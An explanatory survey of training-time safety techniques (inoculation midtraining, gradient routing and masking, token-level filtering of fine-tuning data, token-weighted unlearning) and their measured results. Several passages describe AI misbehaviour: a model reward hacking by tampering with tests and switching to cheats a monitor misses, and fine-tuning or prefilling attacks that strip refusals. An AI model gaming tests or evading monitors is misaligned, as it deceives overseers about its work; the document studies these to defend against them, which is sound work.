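O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that leaving a marker out of the loss can matter a good deal. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed fine-tuning data without picking up the bad behaviour in it. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. These documents described AI systems that misbehave when an invented token is present and behave well otherwise.

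After some ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sports advice. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) contained the invented token. When tested without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new advice questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. On a broader set of tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, mostly carried over to the tests without the token.

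In every stage of training, the researchers masked the loss wherever the next token was the invented token, so the model read it constantly but never learned to write it. They also trained a version without the mask on the same data and settings. The two versions were equally safe before the risky-advice fine-tuning, but afterward the masked version was "markedly safer". It was also slightly more capable. The difference must come from midtraining, because the chat data did not contain the token, and in the risky-advice data it appeared only in system prompts, which carried no loss in either version. The documents averaged about 590 tokens, so the mask affected only a tiny part of the training signal.

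O'Brien and colleagues do not yet understand why this helps. They invented a token partly because a developer can stop a model from writing it, which prevents the model from putting itself into the context where misbehaviour is allowed. A model without the mask might write the token in its own answers, which would explain the gap. Counting how often the token appears in those answers would show whether it does.

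Masking did not keep the bad behaviour tied to the token. When the system prompt used the ordinary words "quarantine mode", which resemble the invented token's name, misaligned answers to advice questions rose from 21% to 51%. The method was also unreliable in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion. A simpler technique did better on the advice questions and about as well on the broader tests. It uses a system prompt that openly asks for harmful advice during fine-tuning, then removes that prompt afterwards.

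## Confining flagged text to parameters that are later deleted

O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to attach bad behaviour to a marker in the prompt, but the marker did not fully contain it. A developer can instead attach unwanted knowledge to a fixed part of the network and delete that part after training. The model still trains on the flagged text, but the text changes only the parameters that will be deleted.

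*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced this approach for language models. Each training example produces a gradient for every parameter, and ordinary training applies all of these gradients. Gradient routing multiplies them by a mask that depends on the example, so the developer controls which parameters learn from which text. The weighted loss introduced earlier gives a flagged token a single weight for the whole model, whereas gradient routing can give it a weight of 0 for most of the model and 1 for a small region.

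### One training step

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treats the remaining parameters as the main ones. In a model with 64 million parameters, the reserved part of each layer was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units that process each token separately.

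| Training example | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled safe | Main only | Main only |

Suppose the developer wants to remove Spanish. For a story flagged as Spanish, the whole network predicts each token, and training computes the gradients for all parameters as usual. It then sets the gradients of the main parameters to zero, which leaves these updates:

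reserved parameters: θ_res ← θ_res − η ∇L(flagged story)

main parameters: θ_main ← θ_main

Unlabelled stories get ordinary training. For stories confidently labelled as English, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero before the model makes its predictions, so the main parameters learn to work without them. The developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently when training ends, so the main parameters must also work alone in the finished model.

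Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the signals that pass backwards between layers, not to the parameters' own gradients. Blocking those signals distorts the updates to earlier layers and still lets flagged text change some weights outside the reserved region. When Shilov and colleagues tried the older method on Wikipedia, the model finished training with about the same losses as an ordinary filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through.

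### Absorption

When filtering misses unwanted text, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from missed text still ends up in the reserved parameters. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, training on flagged text builds features in the reserved parameters that help predict text across the whole subject. These features then also help the model predict unlabelled text on that subject. This reduces the model's errors on the unlabelled text, so training pushes the main parameters less towards learning the same features.

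In a test of gradient routing, a 28-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

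Absorption requires the reserved parameters to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that sends flagged and unflagged text through separate modules. Stories wrongly left unflagged never reached the module for flagged text, so deleting that module removed the topic only when every story was labelled correctly.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

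Shilov and colleagues tested absorption on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed them. At every nonzero share they tested, their method left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did.

They also measured leakage by comparing the model with ordinary models trained on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that the labels missed, but its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage was therefore 0.7%, while a filter's is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

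These leakage figures may be somewhat too low because deleting parameters can raise a model's loss by more than its missing knowledge explains, as can masking the loss on medical words. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary item after training, but they did not do this for the leakage measurements.

The method also made the model worse at English than filtering did. Even with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. When the classifier caught every Spanish story, filtering removed Spanish just as well as masking. Masking's advantage was especially large when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of them.

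To look for absorption directly, the researchers measured how much unlabelled stories would change each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish stories changed the reserved parameters much more than English stories did, as expected under absorption. But English stories changed the main parameters only slightly more than Spanish stories did. The size of the updates therefore cannot fully explain the low leakage, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

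### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The missed Spanish stories were a random sample, unlike the errors of a real classifier. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They used the site's own topic classifier to find biology articles, labeling each article with only its highest-scoring topic. Articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens, but articles on medicine or the environment also contained biology.

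They compared masking with two filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss, as a share of the full unfiltered run's compute. This share is the inverse of the compute slowdown used earlier. A developer wants a low figure in the first row and high figures in the others.

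| Test articles | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography and history | 110% | 115% | 95% |

Masking removed more biology than the broad filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects. It also removed more biology than the narrow filter, but did worse on everything else. Shilov and colleagues point out that masking had the higher loss on biology at any given loss on the other subjects. However, this compares the finished masked model with filtered models partway through training, and a developer could use the finished filtered model if its remaining 5% were acceptable.

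The paper reports the penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another, relative to a model trained without a filter. The gap between masking and filtering is larger because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps on fewer subjects, and so learned more about culture, geography and history. Measured in compute, the masked model was about 14% behind the model trained with the narrow filter and 17% behind the one trained with the broad filter.

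The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. They included the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Masking was thus about seven times as hard to undo as RMU, and as hard to undo as filtering. The 92 million tokens equal about two-thirds of the biology text in the original corpus, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original training on biology. Part of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with a narrow-filter model stopped early, at a similar loss on general knowledge, the two took about equally long to recover. The masked model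 improved faster at first, which suggests that deletion had only superficially removed some of its biology knowledge.

Keeping the reserved parameters could in principle give vetted users a complete model from the same training run. With the settings above, however, the complete model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, because biology articles could change only a tiny part of the network. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more hidden units and let biology articles change some shared weights, that figure rose to 70%, but the figure for the public model, after deletion, also rose from 1% to 12%.

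### Article labels and token labels

All these gains came without finer labels. A medical article may contain two paragraphs of biology, just as the gardening page contained two sentences on poison. With masking, developers can leave the article unlabelled and rely on absorption to store much of the biology in the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues did not compare masking with a token filter, so it is unclear which handles mixed articles better.

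Roland and colleagues illustrate this sorting in their larger models, where the labels covered whole datasets. When they deleted the parameters reserved for a subject, the loss in a few example sentences rose mainly on specialist words, such as "viral" and "latency" in a sentence on herpes. It barely changed on ordinary words, which the model can learn to predict from any text. Filtering whole datasets produced a similar pattern, so a coarse label can have a fairly precise effect even without masking.

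Gradient routing can also act on single tokens. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that when the word to predict was "California", it could affect only one dimension of the activations passed between certain layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California".

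They then routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small region of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by training on two of the hazardous papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on hazardous biology was almost the same (0.17) when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to produce those words.

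This is evidence that a short word list can cover a subject beyond the listed words, but an attack that uses only two papers is very weak. The list also ignored context, so "cell" counted as virology in an article about prisons. Cloud and colleagues expect that some subjects will need routing decisions based on whole passages. Nobody has yet combined gradient masking with a context-sensitive token classifier like the one Rathi and Radford built.

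### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues scaled the approach to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on virology always updates the virology module, and it also updates the main parameters about half the time so that the model can share general knowledge between subjects. When the labels were correct, GRAM removed knowledge of the sensitive subjects about as well as filtering did at every model size. It also needs fewer training runs. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations after a single run, while filtering needs a separate run for each combination.

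GRAM removed ability on the sensitive subjects better than filtering did only when labels were missing. In a test on models with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid half the labels. The filtered models kept 85% of their ability on the sensitive subjects and GRAM kept 60%, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to match them. On general text, the filtered models kept 99% and GRAM kept 96%. The missing labels were random, as in the Spanish experiment, and Roland and colleagues list errors that follow a pattern as an open question. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or used it in its Claude models.

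These methods all require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts gradient masking to finished models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer in these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The paper's method, REX, adds eight experts per layer, copied from the existing experts used most for hazardous text compared with general text. During further training, hazardous papers update only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and both update the router. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what remains.

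Labels again covered whole collections of text, but the router routed each token separately. After training, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text and at most about 20% on general text. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
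|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

REX held up much better under fine-tuning, but the comparison favours it. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back during fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge. A developer can do this before release, but someone who fine-tunes the public model does not have those experts. Deletion also did not always lower accuracy the most. In Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step lowered it further to 29.6%. REX also reduced general knowledge more than RMU did in Qwen3.5, lowering MMLU by 5.2 points before fine-tuning, while RMU left it unchanged. Most of the MMLU losses were in biology and health.

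*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test. A monitor recognised only one kind of tampering. When the researchers penalised the responses it flagged, the model switched to another kind and cheated in about 26% of its responses. When they instead let flagged responses update only a set of added neurons, and then deleted those neurons, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero.

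The result looks like absorption, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for that explanation. The model may never have tried the undetected cheats because the detected one already earned the full reward. In smaller models, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

The other explanation cannot apply to fine-tuning on fixed examples, because the model does not choose what to try. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of those. After deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 test tasks even when the prompt told it to, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and masking had no clear advantage.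 Unflagged transcripts update both sets of added neurons, so some useful skills can also end up in the set the developer deletes.

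## Dropping unsafe tokens or whole samples from fine-tuning data

Many companies let customers use their own data to fine-tune a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. This can weaken the refusals even when the data look harmless. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open chat model, to summarise everyday conversations. Its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.

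A provider can drop risky samples from the customer's data, or keep every sample and mask the loss on risky tokens. The case for masking tokens began with a finding about where safety training has its effect within a response.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argued that the safety training of the time mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began the answers of the base model, which has no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can look safe on such a test if it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal.

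Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a concentrated effect. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few positions, because the model had assigned very low probability to a compliant opening.

Later training methods extended the effect further into the response. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. This cut the success rate of a 40-token prefilling attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

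Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made more progress by changing the order of the training data. They applied DPO to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in stages, from easy pairs of answers to hard ones. They then measured suppression, the drop in the log probability of each token in an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO, which made a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the staged version, which made it about 8,100 times less likely. Harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. The only attacks they tested were jailbreaks of the finished model, so we don't know whether deeper suppression also survives a customer's fine-tuning.

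### Protecting the first tokens or masking them

If a few positions matter most, a provider could protect those positions and train normally on the rest. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that does this. It multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight that depends on how far fine-tuning has already moved the model:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ), with rₜ = p(xₜ) now / p(xₜ) before fine-tuning

Every weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. The constant βₜ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the second to fifth, and 0.89 after that. The model can still learn to begin its answers differently, but the shrinking weights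 limit how much those first tokens change.

With this loss, the share of harmful answers after training on the 100 harmful examples fell from 88.9% to 4.6%. After training on conversation summaries, it fell from 23.4% to 3.2%, while the summary score dropped only from 51.7 to 50.1. The drop was larger for Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. A second model, from Google's Gemma family, lost no accuracy on the same problems.

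Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, tried a cruder method, masking the loss on the first five tokens of every response. The model became safer on HEx-PHI but worse at following ordinary instructions. Many useful answers begin with their main content. For example, one training response to a multiple-choice question begins with the letter of the correct option, so the mask excludes the most important part from the loss. A mask also stops all learning at those positions, whereas the weights above only slow it.

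Li and colleagues also found that some later tokens pulled the model towards unsafe behaviour. These included words such as "crime", but also words with no obvious connection to harm. A rule based on position would miss them, so the researchers looked for a way to score each token.

### Scoring a token with two reference models

Their method, TOSS, starts by fine-tuning two copies of the original model. One copy learns from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other from good examples of the customer's kind of task. TOSS then runs both copies over the customer's data and gives each response token a score:

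score(xₜ) = log p_harmful(xₜ) − log p_useful(xₜ)

This is the difference between the two copies' losses on the token. The invented probabilities below show how it separates a risky opening from a useful one.

| Token | Probability in the harmful copy | Probability in the useful copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", opening an answer about forging a passport | 0.60 | 0.05 | log 12 = 2.48 |
| "D", opening an answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.30 | 0.75 | log 0.4 = −0.92 |

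TOSS ranks all the response tokens in the dataset together and masks the loss on the top 10%. Both tokens above come at the start of a response, so masking the first five tokens of each response would remove both, while TOSS is likely to remove only "Sure". Lin and colleagues had already selected pretraining tokens by comparing losses, and some unlearning methods use reference models in a similar way.

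Tokens have to be ranked across the whole dataset. When Li and colleagues masked the same share of every sample, safety was much worse, because this left many unsafe tokens in harmful samples and removed useful ones from harmless samples. Global ranking masked a far larger share of the tokens in harmful samples and almost none in many harmless samples.

An iterative version, TOSS-Pro, improves the harmful copy. It finds the samples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the harmful training set, trains the harmful copy again and rescores the data. Two rounds were enough to clearly improve safety. Adding randomly chosen samples instead did not improve it.

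### SEAL, which drops whole samples

The main rival in these experiments was SEAL, a method that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had introduced for the same problem. SEAL gives each sample i a single weight wᵢ, which applies to all its tokens, and searches for weights that produce a safe model:

choose w to minimise L_safe(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimises Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the average loss per token on sample i, and L_safe is the loss on a separate set of safe responses. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every choice of weights. SEAL instead trains one model on both datasets at once and gradually lowers the weights of samples that the model fits badly. The provider then drops the lowest-ranked samples, usually 20% of the data. The model can presumably also fit a sample badly because the sample is difficult, so the provider may drop some useful samples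 too.

Shen and colleagues built a test dataset, RedOrca, from 90,000 ordinary instructions with responses and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones (about 20% of the total). They measured win rates, the percentage of prompts on which a judge model prefers the answer of a model trained with a given method to that of a model fine-tuned on all the data. A win rate of 50 means no difference. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 69.3, compared with 56.3 for dropping samples at random. Mixing a few examples of safe refusals into the selected data raised SEAL's win rate to 77.3.

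Selection mattered less when little data remained. For another model, keeping a random 20% of the samples improved safety by 15.2 points, and keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked best improved it by about 14, presumably because less training leaves more of the original safety behaviour in place. When the provider kept 80%, SEAL's selection improved safety by 16 to 19 points and random selection by only 5.

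### TOSS against SEAL

Li and colleagues used the same dataset and kind of test, with GPT-4o as the judge. They tested usefulness on SlimOrca, the source of the ordinary instructions in RedOrca.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, HEx-PHI | Llama 3 8B, SlimOrca | Llama 2 7B, HEx-PHI | Llama 2 7B, SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking random tokens | 65.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| Adding safety examples | 64.6 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
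| SEAL | 68.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

TOSS did better than SEAL on both goals in both models. The random mask scored 65.0 on HEx-PHI with Llama 3 without selecting anything, so other scores on that scale are best read relative to it.

The win rate also only compares the model with a badly damaged one, so a high win rate doesn't mean that the model is safe. For Llama 3, Li and colleagues found no standard refusal phrase in 87.0% of HEx-PHI answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 73.9% with SEAL, 54.5% with TOSS and 43.6% with TOSS-Pro. These figures overstate the danger, because the model sometimes refused in other words. One reply to a request about lacing food with drugs began "Oh no, little one!" and recommended healthy snacks. TOSS reduced the damage considerably but did not prevent it. On a harmfulness scale from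 1 to 5, ordinary fine-tuning scored 4.18, SEAL 3.02, TOSS 2.72 and TOSS-Pro 2.09.

SEAL dropped only 10% of the samples in this comparison, so even a perfect ranking would have left about half of the harmful ones in the data. That seems unfair to SEAL, but the small cut probably explains little of the gap between SEAL and TOSS. SEAL's HEx-PHI score was almost the same when Shen and colleagues dropped 20%, and TOSS stayed ahead at the other cut-offs that Li and colleagues tried.

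Li and colleagues tested the choice of unit more directly by averaging the TOSS scores over each sample and dropping the worst samples whole. This did substantially worse than masking tokens, perhaps partly because a few very unsafe tokens barely raise the mean of a long response. It would help to know how a model trained only on the 90,000 ordinary samples performs, because that would show what a perfect sample filter could achieve, and so how much of TOSS's advantage comes from masking tokens instead of dropping samples and how much from SEAL's mistakes.

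The advantage also depended on the data. Each row below compares the methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. HH is a second set of safety prompts, from Anthropic.

| Harmful samples in the data | HH, SEAL | HH, TOSS | HEx-PHI, SEAL | HEx-PHI, TOSS | SlimOrca, SEAL | SlimOrca, TOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 60.6 |
| About 20% | 58.2 | 88.8 | 68.8 | 87.5 | 57.4 | 68.4 |
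| 30% | 67.2 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 69.7 | 54.1 | 65.8 |
| 50% | 61.9 | 81.2 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 52.5 | 65.7 |
| 70% | 58.0 | 78.2 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

TOSS was ahead in every cell but one, and its lead on HEx-PHI was much larger at 20% than at any other share. The exception was HEx-PHI in the first row, where the two methods tied. The data in that row contained no openly harmful samples, but it did include some harmless-looking ones known to weaken refusals, which filters for openly harmful text cannot handle.

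### Dependence on the reference models

TOSS needs a set of harmful examples, and in the main experiments this set closely resembled the harmful data to be filtered out. The harmful copy was trained on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, the same kind of material that supplied the harmful samples in RedOrca. The useful copy was trained on OpenOrca, from which SlimOrca derives. Some of the gain in usefulness may therefore come from favouring tokens that resemble the test set. However, TOSS also did well when the customer's task was mathematics, with 63.0% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 60.6% for SEAL, and a win rate of 93.2 on HEx-PHI, compared with 53.0 for SEAL.

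The token filter depends heavily on the quality of the harmful copy. With Llama 2, reducing the copy's training set from 1,300 harmful samples to 1,000 lowered the HEx-PHI win rate from about 70 to 56. With 500 samples it fell to 44, so the filter left the model less safe than no filter. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised all three versions to about 74. TOSS-Pro relies on finding more harmful samples in the customer's data, so it may not work when the data contain none.

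Li and colleagues also tested the method with privacy violations left out of the reference set but added to the customer's data. The share of HEx-PHI answers without a refusal phrase fell from 87.6% to 53.0%, about the same as with a full reference set. This is encouraging, but HEx-PHI covers eleven categories of harm, so the average is weak evidence about privacy requests in particular. Filtering with a reference set of harmful samples would probably also miss traits hidden in data that look harmless to any reader.

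Because scores are relative, a token that both copies predict equally well gets a score of 0, however dangerous it is. The cutoff is also relative, so TOSS masks the highest-scoring 10% of response tokens even in a clean dataset. One of its partly masked samples is an ordinary explanation of why a sleek vehicle needs less energy than a bulky one. The masking did no visible harm in the dataset without openly harmful samples, where usefulness rose, but it could do more harm for a customer with little data or an unusual task.

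The right cut-off also varies from model to model. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the full Alpaca dataset of ordinary instructions barely affected Llama 3's safety but severely damaged Qwen2.5's. After the researchers dropped the riskiest 20% of samples from another dataset, Dolly, Llama 3 still complied with 60.00% of the requests in one benchmark, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning.

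### An outside comparison

A different method, also called *DataShield*, provides a more independent comparison of TOSS and SEAL. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested both as baselines for it, so they had no stake in which of the two did better. They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions with no harmful samples deliberately added, and had each method remove 20% of the data. Their method scores text by whether its internal representations in three other models are more like those of unsafe or safe responses, and can then drop whole samples or mask short spans.

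The table gives the average attack success rate on Dolly over the four models and two benchmarks. SOT is a newer method that works on whole samples.

| Method | Unit | Scores from other models | Scores from the model being fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | None | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| SEAL | Sample | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| TOSS | Token | 44.9% | 25.4% |
| SOT | Sample | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| DataShield | Sample | 14.2% | Not applicable |
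| DataShield | Span | 15.6% | Not applicable |

When TOSS could use the target model, it did slightly better than SEAL but worse than SOT. This agrees with the near tie that Li and colleagues found on data without openly harmful samples. TOSS seems to have a large lead only on datasets with many openly harmful responses. Even a better token-level method may do worse than a sample-level method with better scores.

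TOSS did badly when Wu and colleagues reused its masks on four other models. For two of them, attack success was higher than with no filtering. Wu and colleagues suspect the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. One model's tokenizer may keep "malware" as a single token while another's splits it into "mal" and "ware", so a mask made for the first model can miss its target in the second. Li and colleagues had reused masks successfully, but only between Llama models with the same tokenizer. Filtering by character spans or whole samples avoids this problem. TOSS also lost its advantage in usefulness when its masks were reused, scoring slightly below SEAL for every model and dataset.

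Individual tokens are also harder to score because each token's representation carries information from the text before it. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, harmless words that followed "bomb" still had high risk scores. They corrected for this by scoring only the increase in risk at each position, which lowered attack success from 14.1% to 9.4% on one benchmark and from 11.9% to 7.7% on the other.

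Even with that correction, masking spans had almost no advantage over dropping whole samples. Across both datasets, dropping samples led to an attack success rate of 15.1% and a usefulness score of 67.7, while masking spans led to 14.9% and 67.2. The two versions score text slightly differently, but this is the closest available comparison of units outside the TOSS experiments. Keeping the safe parts of a sample may matter less with ordinary instruction data, since a provider can drop a fifth of the samples and still have thousands of similar ones.

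Dropping samples also takes less time. DataShield's sample version took 64 minutes to prepare about 14,000 Dolly samples for a 27-billion-parameter model. Its span version took 118 minutes, TOSS took 675, and SEAL took 835.

Masking may also leave a model vulnerable to prefilling attacks, but Li and colleagues tested only ordinary requests. If TOSS masks the "Sure" that opens a harmful answer but misses some of what follows, the model still learns to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, and prefilling attacks exploit that ability. Dropping the whole sample would avoid this problem.

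## Unlearning selected words or whole passages

Unlearning tries to remove what a model already knows, whereas filtering fine-tuning data keeps it from learning something new. The developer supplies a forget set, the text whose effect should disappear, and a retain set, text the model should handle as well as before. Most methods target every token in the forget set equally, but several recent ones target only the words that seem to carry the knowledge.

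### Gradient ascent and RMU

The simplest method, reversing the sign of the ordinary loss, is called gradient ascent. It minimises

L_forget(θ) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum covers every token in the forget set. This loss can fall without limit, so training can go on pushing long after the model has forgotten the text, until it can no longer write at all. Developers therefore add the ordinary loss on the retain set and stop early. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that treats the forget text as the rejected answer in DPO. Its pressure on a text fades as the text becomes less likely than it was in the original model.

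RMU works on activations instead of probabilities. The developer chooses a layer, a random direction u and a length c, and trains the model on two terms:

forget set: Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − c·u‖²

retain set: Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(original)‖²

hₜ is the chosen layer's activation at token t. The first term pushes the activations on forget text towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values.

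Gradient ascent and RMU both treat "the" in a forget passage the same way as the name of a pathogen. Gradient ascent makes "the" less likely after "in", and the parameters that produce "in the" here also produce it everywhere else. RMU scrambles the activations at "the" too, and relies on the retain set to teach the model when to leave them unchanged. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model treated with RMU a passage on the forgotten subject, about bacteria in urine cultures, and it continued with slashes and stray punctuation.

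The damage can also spread to unrelated knowledge. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) measured this on TOFU, which has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. When Zhou and colleagues used NPO to make the model forget 5% of the authors, its score on everything it was supposed to keep fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

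### A forget loss with a weight for each word

Token-level methods give each token in the forget set a weight zₜ between 0 and 1. With gradient ascent, the full loss becomes:

L(θ) = − Σ_retain log p(xₜ) + Σ_forget zₜ · log p(xₜ)

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Who won the Halden Prize, and when?" with the answer "The prize went to Ilsa Verrin on 9 March 1961." If each word is one token and unlearning lowers the probability of every targeted word from 0.9 to 0.1, the forget loss falls by log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2, for each targeted word.

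| Words | Weight, whole answer | Weight, selected words | Loss reduction, whole answer | Loss reduction, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The prize went to" | 1 | 0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| "Ilsa Verrin" | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| "on" | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| "9 March 1961" | 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Total | | | 22.0 | 11.0 |

When the loss covers the whole answer, half of the reduction in loss comes from words that reveal nothing. Making "to" unlikely after "went" lowers the loss as much as forgetting the winner's name does, but it damages a phrase the model uses constantly. When the loss covers only selected words, damaging that phrase doesn't lower the loss.

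The right weights depend on the question. If the question were "When did Ilsa Verrin win the Halden Prize?", the date would be the only new information in the answer, because her name is already in the question.

### Five ways to choose the words

Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT to mark the unwanted words. They also tried a smaller language model, DistilBERT, which is given the answer with one word hidden and predicts the missing word. If the prediction is correct, the word counts as general, and otherwise as unwanted. In the example, DistilBERT could easily predict "to", but not "Ilsa".

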